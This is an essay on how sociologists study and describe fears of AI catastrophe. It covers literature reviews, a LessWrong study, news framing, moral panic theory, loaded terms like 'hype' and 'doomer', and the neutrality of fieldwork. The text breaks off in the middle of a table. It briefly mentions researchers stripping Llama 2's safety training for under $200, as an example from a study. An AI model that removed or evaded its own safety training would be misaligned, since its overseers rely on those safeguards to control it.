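Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers about AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers. At least two of the three authors read each paper.

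They asked how the papers define AI, connect it with existential risk, and treat timing, probability and plausibility. They also asked which economic, material and social conditions the papers discuss.

Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define AI by comparing it with humans, often through games or benchmarks. Many link the loss of control to AI becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, and tend to assume that this will happen. Estimates of dates and probabilities are very common. One philosopher, for instance, argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcomes and more to how AI is embedded in society now, and they provide a list of questions for examining predictions of catastrophe.

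They call the papers' claims "often unsubstantiated" and conclude that the predicted futures are closer to "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. The table separates findings from judgments.

| Topic | What another reader could check in the papers | Added judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Many compare AI with humans | The comparison is misleading |
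| Consciousness | Authors assume AI will attain it and don't show how | This is highly speculative |
| Numbers | Many estimate dates and probabilities | The calculations are questionable |
| Background conditions | Almost none discusses chips, money or politics | The predictions are less plausible as a result |
| Overall | | Policymakers shouldn't give the risk priority |

Bareis and colleagues set out to assess plausibility, because regulators have to decide which possible futures deserve their attention. They never promised to withhold judgment, but a sociologist who wants to avoid a verdict could still use most of the middle column.

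"Often unsubstantiated" could describe the papers or judge the claims themselves. If it means that a paper gives no evidence for a claim, another reader can check. If it means that nobody has good evidence, 81 papers aren't enough to show it, particularly since blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, according to an earlier review that Bareis and colleagues cite.

The finding about background conditions holds only in a weaker form. Bareis and colleagues kept only papers that were mainly about existential risk, so they would probably have excluded a paper about the supply of chips. The gap they found may therefore partly reflect academic specialisation. Discussing these conditions also wouldn't necessarily make catastrophe look less likely. A shortage of chips would slow AI down, but rivalry between governments might lead them to neglect safety.

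Bareis and colleagues also mostly use words like "many" and "few" instead of counts, so readers can't tell whether "many" means 20 papers or 60. They treat the two sides differently. When authors put a probability on catastrophe, Bareis and colleagues say the number lends them an "aura" of objectivity. When the philosopher David Thorstad argues that physical limits will slow AI's progress, they say he points to "concrete bottlenecks". They suggest that readers ask whether an author has an interest in drawing attention to AI development. They could easily have added a question about whether the author has an interest in playing down the danger.

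Their introduction contains an error that a sociologist could correct without any opinion about AI. They say that ties between Vice President JD Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen has publicly rejected the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity, and he campaigns against regulation based on it.

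### LessWrong before and after ChatGPT

Another group of researchers studied LessWrong, a forum whose members discussed AI catastrophe long before most people had heard of it. They classified 884 posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

Researchers first read 20 posts and comments closely, and then six long posts. From these they distinguished "abstract" risk, in which a future AI causes disaster by itself, from "tangible" risk, in which people misuse existing systems. They wrote 32 example sentences for each type and had a language model measure how closely each post resembled them. On a test set of 40 posts, this method matched the researchers' agreed classification 85% of the time. Any two researchers working separately had agreed about 80% of the time.

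The share of posts closer to tangible risk rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% afterwards. A stricter analysis, which left out uncertain classifications, gave a shift of 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers call this medium to large, though by the usual convention a medium effect is 0.5. The shift after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 was smaller, at 0.29, and was no longer statistically significant when they excluded more of the uncertain posts.

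Some of the change may come from the method. At least one of the tangible example sentences mentions ChatGPT, so a post from 2023 might resemble the tangible examples more closely than an older post just because it used the new word.

The researchers also say that the forum isn't divided into camps, since 94% of authors wrote about both types of risk when even uncertain classifications were counted. This figure is hard to believe. If 39.5% of all 884 posts had been about tangible risks, that would be about 350 posts. Unless many posts had several authors, at most 350 of the 454 authors, or 77%, could have written one.

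Unlike these problems, the study's conclusion involves a verdict on AI. The researchers say that the forum shifted from what is theoretically possible "toward what is demonstrably real". They could have described the same shift without a verdict, as one from future systems acting by themselves to people misusing existing ones. The "tangible" posts also contain predictions. One describes how its authors removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model that anyone can download, for less than $200. They demonstrated that this can be done, but not that anyone would use the resulting model to cause a disaster.

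In an "abstract" post that the researchers quote, the writer calls it a misconception that advanced AI is dangerous because of self-awareness, and locates the danger in any plan powerful enough to achieve a superhumanly ambitious goal. Many of the 81 papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed depend on AI becoming conscious, but this argument doesn't, so a good objection to those papers might not apply to it. A sociologist who studied only journals, or only the forum, would misdescribe what people concerned about AI believe.

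### Experts and newspapers

In the talk on AI as existential risk, Galanos applied the social construction of technology, a theory that social groups interpret a technology differently until one interpretation becomes dominant. Researchers in symbolic AI, who write explicit rules for computers to follow, remember "AI winters", when funding dried up after promises had failed. They have often criticised claims of existential risk. Specialists in neural networks used to avoid the label "AI", but many took it up again as their methods succeeded. Galanos thinks Geoffrey Hinton's return to the label helped make neural networks synonymous with AI.

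This account is fairly symmetrical, since it gives a social reason for scepticism as well as for alarm. Galanos is less even-handed in writing that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk popularised "doomsday scenarios despite little to no AI programming knowledge". Their programming experience can be checked, but the word "despite" implies that a lack of it counts against them. This would be fair only if programming were the relevant expertise, and Hinton, who has plenty of programming experience, also thinks AI might cause extinction. A neutral version would describe the experience of both prominent believers and prominent sceptics, and leave out "despite".

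*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes research on news coverage as still limited. It mentions an analysis of 30 years of The New York Times that found growing concern about losing control of AI, but also hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news articles from before and after the chatbot's release. The researchers used FrameNet, a database that links words to the kinds of situation, or "frames", they call to mind. After ChatGPT, the frame for warnings took up a much larger share of the coverage, and journalists referred more often to "AI risks" without saying what the risks were. The researchers conclude that coverage became "more risk-focused and/or alarmist".

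The researchers use "and/or" to join two different claims. They can show that coverage became more focused on risk by counting frames, but to show that it became alarmist, they would also have to know how much risk there was. The words used to identify risk frames include "safe" as well as "risk" and "harm", so a journalist who assured readers that a chatbot was safe might have added to the count.

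*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers news from 27 countries. Existential risks ranked fifth of six types, behind societal, legal, content-related and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. The researchers want people who assess risks to use the news as a source. They can learn from it about harms they had missed, but the ranking measures journalists' attention, which a well-funded campaign could change without making AI more or less dangerous. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compares six countries and finds that priorities differed between them, and also between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States.

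### Moral panic

Stanley Cohen developed his model of moral panic in a 1972 book about the British reaction to seaside skirmishes between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. He never defined "panic" exactly. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, says Cohen clearly meant the word in its ordinary sense of sudden and excessive alarm.

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda made this explicit in 1994. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, lists their five criteria:

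- **Concern:** people become more worried about the behaviour of some group.
- **Hostility:** they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** a substantial part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- **Disproportionality:** the concern exceeds the objective harm.
- **Volatility:** the panic appears suddenly and soon subsides.

A sociologist could use polls and newspapers to check most of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic. But checking for disproportionality requires comparing the concern with the danger, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda say that the whole concept "rests on" this criterion. Anyone who calls the concern about AI a moral panic in their sense is therefore claiming that people fear AI more than they should.

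Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, defends this criterion with the example of LSD. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey commission on drugs called LSD the greatest threat facing the country, worse than the Vietnam war. A year later the journal Science published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the detailed refutation in 1971 got much less attention. Goode points out that alcohol, which can harm a fetus and cause hallucinations, provoked far less outrage. He argues that the reaction to LSD was out of proportion, not that the drug was harmless.

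Goode's argument works for LSD because researchers could examine users' chromosomes and compare the drug with alcohol, but nobody can examine the victims of an AI catastrophe. Goode also lists signs that a panic may be under way, including words such as "terrifying" and "unprecedented". Such words don't help much with AI, because they would also describe a real threat of extinction.

Slačálek goes further in *Morální panika a její kritici*, concluding that science can't determine what reaction is proportionate. Sheldon Ungar, one of the critics he discusses, argued that disproportion makes little sense for risks in general because they always concern the future. This seems too sweeping, since insurers price the risk of future car accidents, but it applies well to an event with no precedent. Goode has a good reply to some of his critics. He says they can't argue both that nobody can compare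 concern with danger and that the concern about LSD was a rational response to the danger. Similarly, a sociologist who won't call the fear of AI excessive because the danger hasn't been measured can't call the fear justified either.

AI also fits the other criteria badly. People disagree openly about the danger, and some have worried about it for decades. Goode finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a "folk devil", Cohen's term for the people everyone blames. In many stories of AI catastrophe, the culprit is a machine that doesn't exist yet. Campaigners do blame the companies building it, but these are among the richest in the world, unlike the powerless young people in Cohen's study.

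Garland notes that sociologists rarely call a reaction a moral panic when they share the moral concern behind it. His example is Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various threats were exaggerated. Jenkins set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet, but found so much of it that he tried to raise public concern instead. He changed his mind because he could check how common it was, whereas a sociologist who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe in 2035 can't yet check whether it will.

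### Harper's "extinction panic"

Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of fears about human extinction, uses "panic" in another sense. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) compares the present with the 1920s, when Winston Churchill and H. G. Wells feared that new weapons would destroy humanity and the Czech play *R.U.R.* showed robots destroying it. Harper defines an extinction panic by its fatalism, the conviction that humanity is beyond redemption and bound to destroy itself.

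By this definition, people can panic about a real danger. Harper says that some Cold War fears were "grounded in all-too-real threats" and that the resemblance to the 1920s "doesn't mean that today's fears have no basis". He even wants governments to spend more on AI and other existential risks. Readers who see only the headline will miss this qualification.

His definition also excludes many people a reader might expect it to cover. Everyone who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement called for reducing the risk of extinction, which would be pointless if extinction were inevitable. The definition fits a person who thinks AI will kill everyone and that nothing can stop it much better than it fits a campaigner for a ban.

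Harper doesn't keep to this meaning. Near the end he writes that "our panics are often puffed up, our predictions simply wrong", which is a claim about proportion. He supports it by saying that machines never replaced human life and labour, although people in the 1920s, 1960s and 1980s predicted they would. But his other examples are less reassuring. In 1924 Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a town, and 21 years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, though these were much larger than an orange. Harper also takes comfort from the fact that humanity has survived every earlier prediction of its end, but nobody could have written the essay if humanity had died out.

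He also suggests that extinction panics are "elite panics", driven by powerful people's anxiety about losing their privileges. This anxiety may explain why some powerful people talk about extinction, but they can still be right about a danger, as Churchill partly was.

### Loaded words and their replacements

A writer can test whether a word contains a verdict by adding the opposite verdict and checking whether the sentence still makes sense. "There was a moral panic about AI, and AI was every bit as dangerous as people feared" contradicts itself, at least by Goode and Ben-Yehuda's definition. So does "The public became aware of the danger, which didn't exist." But "Concern about AI rose" makes sense whether it is followed by "and the danger was real" or "and the danger was imaginary."

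Sociologists can't call a claim "hype" without judging whether it is true, because the word means that people promise or expect too much. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, studied three leading American newspapers and found mostly cautious coverage of everyday uses. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own products. Researchers can establish tone from the articles alone, but not hype, because a very positive article about a very good product wouldn't be hype. People also use the word for warnings about AI's dangers. An example is Popular Science's article on the 2023 extinction statement, *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*.

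The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that proposes "mediated technological drama" as an alternative to "hype". The study found newspapers comparing AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, and it treats journalists as actors in the story as well as reporters of it. "Drama" is an improvement because it doesn't imply that anyone is exaggerating, but some readers will still take it to mean that the conflict is staged.

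"Myth" is harder to judge because scholars use it in a special sense. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) analyses British news about AI as an existential risk, drawing on the critic Roland Barthes, who defined myth as a way of speaking that strips an issue of its politics. A myth in this sense needn't be false, but few people who see the title will know that, and "sci-fi-pilled" suggests that believers got their fears from science fiction. Horváthová also asks how far the fears echo science fiction and how far they reflect genuine risks, but news articles can provide evidence only about the influence of science fiction.

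Some authors openly judge the claims they discuss. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, writes of "unfounded assertions" and "intellectual charlatanism" in speculation about AI. Readers can at least see his judgment, which is harder when a technical term implies it.

Words that imply a danger is real usually attract less notice than words like "panic", which imply that it is exaggerated. "Denial" implies that there is something to deny. Cohen later studied denial, including how people avoid acknowledging atrocities, but those atrocities had happened. "Complacency" implies that people worry less than they should. "Warning" is milder, because people speak of false warnings, whereas "false awareness" sounds odd. But a writer who says that experts "warned" and critics "claimed" still favours the experts.

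| Loaded word | What it implies | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Panic | People worry too much | Rise in concern |
| Hype | People promise or expect too much | Strong predictions, favourable coverage |
| Myth | The story is false, to most readers | Recurring story |
| Doomer | The person is gloomy and irrational | Someone who thinks catastrophe likely, with their estimate |
| Warning | There is probably a danger | Prediction, or statement that AI could cause a catastrophe |
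| Awareness | The danger exists | Concern, or familiarity with the argument |
| Denial | The person refuses to face a fact | Disagreement |
| Complacency | People worry too little | Low concern |

Giving a person's estimate is also more accurate than calling them a "doomer". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Some people would call Hubinger a doomer, but someone who puts that chance at 11%, for example, thinks humanity will probably survive the decade.

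Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that "an online panic erupted" after millions of people "discovered" that leading researchers debate the risk of extinction. "Panic" implies that the reaction was unreasonable. "Discovered" implies only that the debate exists, which is true whether or not the risk is real. A neutral reporter could have written that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Even "concern rose" would need further evidence, because some of those viewers may have been laughing at the post.

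An explanation can take sides even when its wording is neutral. Fortune (2026) noted that Jan Leike's "nearly identical" post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn only 6.1 million views, and suggested that the argument's reach and the political climate had changed, but not obviously the argument itself. This explanation relies on the constancy premise, applied here to an argument instead of a drug. But Leike's complaint that safety was taking second place to products wasn't quite the same, and AI systems had become far more capable by 2026. Readers may have found even the same argument more convincing because they had more evidence for it.

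A sociologist should also keep the words that participants use. If a senator calls the campaign a panic, or a campaigner says that the senator is in denial, the choice of word is part of what the sociologist is studying and belongs in quotation marks with the speaker's name. Readers can be misled when such words appear without quotation marks. A press release by Huber for the University of Zurich contrasts "awareness of actual present threats" with "apocalyptic warnings". These are the university's own words, and because they appear in the sentence that states the finding, readers may mistake the judgment about which threats are real for part of the result.

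## Fieldwork among the parties to a dispute

A sociologist who works from newspapers and forum posts can replace a loaded word before anyone in the dispute sees it. People who give interviews have more influence over the result, because they can refuse to talk, ask to approve the draft, or give the finished article to their allies. *Captives of Controversy* (Scott, Richards and Martin, 1990) is the best evidence of how this affects researchers who try to stay neutral. In it, three colleagues at the University of Wollongong in Australia describe how they each studied a scientific dispute without meaning to join it, but became part of it anyway.

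As methodological relativists, Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards applied Bloor's symmetry to both sides. A methodological relativist may privately think one side is right, but keeps that opinion out of the explanation.

### Foot-and-mouth disease, fluoride and vitamin C

Pam Scott studied the Australian Animal Health Laboratory, which the government built to diagnose livestock diseases that Australia didn't have. In 1981 farmers learned that CSIRO, the national science agency, had permission to import live foot-and-mouth virus. An outbreak would have closed their export markets. Scott had no stake in the dispute and knew almost nothing about it at first. An opponent on the inside told her which documents to request. CSIRO opened its files to her on condition that it clear anything she wrote, and then constantly challenged her interpretations. One supporter of the laboratory called one of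 her papers a "mischievous beat-up", while opponents passed her papers around and invited her to address farmers' groups.

Scott thinks she corrected an imbalance. The laboratory's supporters had dismissed the farmers as emotional, and she showed that values and politics had shaped the supporters' own decisions. But this is a finding about one side, and CSIRO would probably have disliked it whatever method she had used.

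Martin studied the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water to reduce tooth decay. Most earlier social scientists had assumed that fluoridation was right and asked what was wrong with its opponents. One of them, William Gamson, wrote about how to lose a fluoridation referendum so that supporters would know what to avoid. Martin wrote to 51 people in 11 countries and received 36 replies, with both sides responding at about the same rate. Some opponents later sent him numerous articles and the names of people to contact, but no supporter did.

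Martin also interviewed 11 leading supporters and 6 leading opponents in Australia. When he sent them a draft, five of the six opponents commented. Only two supporters responded, one to say that he wanted nothing to do with the article and the other to ask not to be mentioned. Later, all three opponents he approached about his book manuscript commented, compared with 4 of 12 supporters.

Martin's experience isn't a clean test of symmetry. He had long known a prominent critic of fluoridation, and one supporter told him in an interview that he already knew what Martin would conclude, having seen a report of Martin's talk on the suppression of dissenting scientists. Edward Groth, who studied fluoridation in the early 1970s, wasn't a relativist, since he examined the scientific evidence on both sides in detail. Opponents eagerly supplied him with information too, and supporters tried to discredit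 him. Supporters apparently objected to anyone who took the opponents seriously, so a sociologist couldn't have avoided the trouble by giving up relativism.

Richards studied the claim by the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron that large doses of vitamin C help cancer patients. Cameron told her he could have written her paper himself, which disturbed her. Charles Moertel, one of the Mayo Clinic oncologists who had tested vitamin C and found no benefit, praised the style and objectivity of the paper's first part, about the case for vitamin C. But he said the second part, which examined orthodox cancer treatment in the same way, had degenerated into a diatribe.

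Pauling and Cameron let Richards spend several months in their files and gave her an office and a photocopier. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* was too busy to see her, and the director of the National Cancer Institute sent someone else to meet her for an hour. Richards saw a risk that this unequal access would count against Pauling and Cameron. Readers could inspect the private motives of the vitamin C advocates but not those of their opponents, and might conclude that only the advocates had any. She eventually became a participant in the dispute herself, when she reviewed a draft government report on unconventional cancer treatments and opposed its account of the trials.

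### Collins's defence of neutrality

Scott and colleagues drew three conclusions. First, the parties to a dispute will treat a sociologist's study as a resource, whatever its author intended. Second, symmetrical analysis is "almost always more useful to the side with less scientific credibility", because equal treatment benefits that side at the other's expense. Third, the researcher's presence changes the dispute. Scott, for instance, gave participants information about the laboratory's history that they had forgotten or never known.

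One of their own examples fits the second conclusion badly. James Petersen and Gerald Markle claimed to be symmetrical in studying laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy, but the American Cancer Society used their work against it. Scott and colleagues reply that Petersen and Markle weren't really even-handed, since they stressed the political tactics of one side and the scientific tactics of the other. They may be right, but their argument risks being circular, because the prediction can never fail if a study counts as symmetrical only when it annoys the orthodox side.

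Collins replied in *Captives and Victims* (1991) that the three were "almost entirely right" about the dilemma, and wrong only to conclude that trying to be neutral was pointless. He had the same experience when parapsychologists welcomed his research on their dispute with orthodox scientists. But he distinguished how sociologists do their work from the effects it has, which is roughly the distinction between neutrality of method and neutrality of effect. He pointed out that some physicists refused to work on nuclear weapons because they feared the consequences, though the consequences made no difference to how one did the physics. He also warned that governments like to dismiss unwelcome findings about poverty or unemployment as political, and that sociologists make this easier when they agree that all their work is political.

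Martin, Richards and Scott (1991), in *Who's a Captive?*, answered that the symmetrical method isn't neutral either. It affects who will talk to the researcher. A sociologist who chooses it knowing that it helps the side with less authority has taken a position. Funding and career prospects also influence which methods researchers use.

The argument about choosing a method applies to good and bad studies alike, as does the charge of gerrymandering, because every method helps somebody, and so does deciding not to do the study. The argument about access is much stronger. If the supporters of fluoridation stop answering the sociologist's letters, the sociologist learns less about them, and the resulting explanation may be wrong even though it doesn't depend on whether fluoride is safe.

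By 1996 Collins and others were describing the 1990 article as advice to side with the underdog. In *Captivity and Commitment* (1998), Martin denied that he and his co-authors had ever told analysts to take sides, though he conceded in a footnote that they might have suggested it implicitly. He said the article was about what the parties do with a study, and that he and his co-authors had written "almost always", not "always". He also distinguished scientific authority from money and power. The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore had imagined dying smokers suing a tobacco company, and argued that a symmetrical analysis could help the company. Martin agreed, because the company is rich but has less scientific authority than the doctors who testify against it.

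Martin cited seven studies that fit the prediction, including one on nuclear winter. He, Scott or Richards wrote or co-wrote five of them. The three may well be right, but the pattern could also reflect their choice of cases, since researchers who enjoy studying embattled outsiders will meet many who are grateful for the attention.

### Fieldwork on AI

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, the shared practices by which people in the field produce knowledge and decide what to believe. They examined the community's forums, forecasts, papers, prizes and career advice. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the distant future had merged into one community, with members throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

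The paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and suddenly realises that the same community is influencing industry and government. This is a plausible account of how someone comes to work on AI safety, but it leaves out which arguments convinced the student and why. A writer could tell the same story about a student who joins a group concerned with biased software, and people who share that concern would probably find it unfair.

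Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explore the rival AI ethics community in depth, so readers can't tell whether close networks and shared funders are peculiar to AI safety. Their claim that understanding the culture is crucial to evaluating its beliefs is partly right. Shared forums and funders make agreement among experts weaker evidence for their beliefs, but they don't show whether the experts' arguments are sound.

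Ahmed has been less restrained when speaking. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed her alongside the editors of the journal issue that published the study. She said the team chose the subject in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field, and that it would have taught them about AI "hype cycles" even if the community had soon dissolved. When Hendrix asked what she would tell policymakers, she warned against "the manufactured urgency of AI safety". Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, said the paper showed "a very deliberate effort to change the course of science", and described the ideology behind it as anti-human.

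The published abstract and introduction contain no such verdict, and researchers are entitled to opinions. But people she might want to interview can hear what she says on podcasts, and Martin lost the trust of a leading supporter of fluoridation because of a report of a single talk. Critics of the field also cite the study, for example in *Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press.

In the same conversation, Ahmed described encounters and attitudes that weaken the picture of a single community. She had met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Some professors who took Bankman-Fried's money thought of it as just another grant. A researcher who counted members or grants would have classed all these people as believers.

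The anthropologist Beth Singler studied hope as well as fear, in an approach she calls an "anthropology of anxiety". She attended a two-day transhumanist conference of about 60 people at a British university and joined in the discussions. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. She also read the online forum LessWrong, mostly without posting. She found that people in both places told stories about the future that resembled religious accounts of the apocalypse.

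At the conference, Singler suggested to one discussion group that their search for the ultimate basis of ethics sounded like talk about a god. They strongly denied it, but she kept her interpretation and added that they might be drawing on religious language unconsciously. Anthropologists needn't accept everything people say about themselves, but if they can attribute a denial to the unconscious, it is hard to see how the participants could have corrected her. A belief can also resemble a religious one and still be true, but many readers will take the resemblance as a reason to dismiss it.

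Her main example from LessWrong is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew that it might exist and didn't help to create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned the topic and said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. The case is memorable but not typical, since people who worry about AI catastrophe more often fear a system that is indifferent to humans than one that punishes them. Best says that claimants choose examples for their shock value, and researchers are tempted to do the same.

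Singler explains anxiety about AI as a response to "mind out of place", the perception of a mind where people don't expect one. This explanation could be true whether AI is dangerous or harmless, so it is methodologically neutral. But it competes with the simpler explanation that people read an argument and found it convincing. To choose between them, a researcher could test whether people are less afraid of a powerful system that doesn't seem to have a mind.

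*Encoding the Future* (Kaplan, 2024) outlines fieldwork by Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist at Yale, among AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to use interviews, participant observation and media analysis, at work and outside it, to follow two imagined futures, one in which AI helps humanity flourish and one in which it destroys civilisation. This is a good design because he has to explain both optimism and pessimism among people who have similar jobs and often know each other. The Institute for Public Knowledge's *Spencer Kaplan* describes a somewhat different focus for his dissertation. There, he examines how researchers use techniques borrowed from the human sciences and the management of workers to study and deploy systems that they often say are beyond comprehension and control.

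Kaplan's grant summary makes one small judgment when it calls AI "an already impactful—and harmful—technology". Few people would deny that AI has done some harm, but the summary states present harms as fact while presenting catastrophe as a future that people imagine. Those who think present harms deserve more attention than extinction make the same distinction.

Recent interviewers have paid more attention to researchers than to campaigners. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, held in August and September 2025. The participants included seven research scientists at leading AI companies and four who had left such companies. All were anonymous, which probably made them franker but prevents readers from checking, for example, whether someone who predicted rapid progress owned shares in their employer.

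Social Change Lab has produced a report on AI safety as a social movement. Cathy Rogers, one of its authors, told Transformer that AI safety might learn from the climate movement. Campaigners can use such research much as supporters of fluoridation could use Gamson's. A sociologist who wanted to explain activists rather than advise them would ask other questions, such as why someone who accepts the argument about extinction joins a protest instead of applying for a job at a laboratory.

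### Who has less scientific authority?

To apply the 1990 prediction to AI, a sociologist has to know which side has less scientific authority. This was fairly easy in the vitamin C dispute. Pauling had a Nobel Prize, but the cancer institutes, the leading journals and the clinical trials were all against him. People who warn of AI catastrophe can cite Hinton and Bengio, and their critics can cite eminent scientists too.

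Each camp can also call the other ignorant. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many hardly knew the basic concepts of alignment research, while the safety researchers in the survey knew less about some difficult parts of machine learning. Ahmed thinks neither kind of expertise is enough. She said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that policymakers should listen to people who study AI's social aspects at least as much as to technical experts. If she is right, Hinton has less authority on this subject than his fame suggests, and so do the computer scientists who disagree with him.

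Both camps also present themselves as the weaker party. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. PauseAI, in its fundraising appeal *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describes a protest of 300 people in London as the largest ever held for AI safety and says its money will run out in October 2026. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a chief executive who talks about extinction and a volunteer who protests have very different resources. But as Martin pointed out about the tobacco company, resources aren't the same as scientific authority, so neither description settles which camp is weaker.

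The dispute also has more than two sides. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, who chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a murderer. Stop AI has also criticised Yudkowsky. A study that treated all these people symmetrically might help Stop AI most, which probably has the least scientific standing of them, and might embarrass the researchers who share its fear of extinction.

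The prediction works better if we ask about authority with a particular audience. Richards thought her even-handed account seemed favourable to vitamin C partly because almost everything else on the subject was hostile to it. Much of the social research on AI catastrophe, including several of the studies of texts described above, is critical of the people who predict it. Sociologists who have read that work might find a symmetrical study surprisingly favourable to those people. Researchers at an AI safety institute, whose colleagues take the risk for granted, might find the same study dismissive. The study could therefore help the advocates when sociologists read it, and help their critics when the institute's researchers do.

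This is less convenient than the original rule, because nobody can say in advance whether symmetry will help the critics or the advocates. The side it helps can also change over time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Fifteen years ago these researchers had little standing in computer science, and a symmetrical study would very likely have helped them. By 2026 some of them were advising governments, so the same treatment could harm them.

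### Access, money and membership

Richards's experience with Pauling's files has a parallel in AI. Advocates have argued with each other on public forums for years, so anyone can read their doubts, quarrels and tactical advice. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users recommend playing down a project's links to effective altruism. The finding is fair and unflattering, but a lobbyist for an AI company could give similar advice in a private email that no sociologist would ever see. A researcher who relies on easily obtained material may make the advocates look unusually calculating just because their discussions are easier to observe.

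Access to the companies is harder to get, and a researcher may have to accept conditions, as Scott did with CSIRO. Employment can provide access but also creates ties. Kaplan worked at an AI startup before graduate school, and Foresight Institute's *Spencer Kaplan* lists a Microsoft Research internship for summer 2026. His funders, which include the US National Science Foundation, are not obvious parties to the dispute. Singler did her research within a project at an institute for science and religion, and was an associate fellow of a Cambridge centre whose sister organisation studies existential risk. The first tie might encourage her to notice religious patterns, and the second to take the risk seriously. She disclosed both, so readers can look for either influence in her work.

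Funders can also affect a study before it starts, because applicants describe people in terms they hope reviewers will like. A summary of a doctoral project on effective altruism, published by the UCLA Bedari Kindness Institute, refers to the movement's "techno-utopian vision". The student may have chosen that description after careful reading, but the summary describes research that "will investigate" the movement, so the description preceded most of the fieldwork. If a foundation that supports AI safety had funded the project, the summary would probably have used a different phrase, and critics would have had the same reason to be suspicious.

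Some researchers belong to the community they study. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* draws on interviews with ten people associated with the more troubled offshoots of the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong. The writer belongs to that community, and the interviewees included the writer's former partners and the father of a child's best friend. The writer reports getting unusual access and honesty from people who are often hostile to outsiders. An outsider could hardly have obtained those interviews, but might have found it easier to publish something the interviewees would hate.

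*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey and interview study of experts in AI safety and ethics, includes a statement that three of its authors also engage with technical AI safety. Such statements are useful, but they can't tell readers which questions the authors never thought to ask. Former members have a different problem, which is access. Émile Torres, another guest on Hendrix's podcast, spent ten years in the movement, working largely on AI safety, and is now one of its harshest critics. Someone with that history understands the jargon and knows whom to contact, but people still in the movement may not agree to talk.

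## Surveys of experts and experiments on the public

Some disputes about AI catastrophe are about what people think, such as how many AI researchers are worried and whether talk of extinction makes the public forget about biased software. Sociologists can answer these questions by asking enough people, and the answers hold whether or not AI is dangerous. But the way researchers describe the answers may still depend on whether they think it is.

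### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Scholars of AI ethics often say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

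Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present problems or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

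The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks an effect that was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
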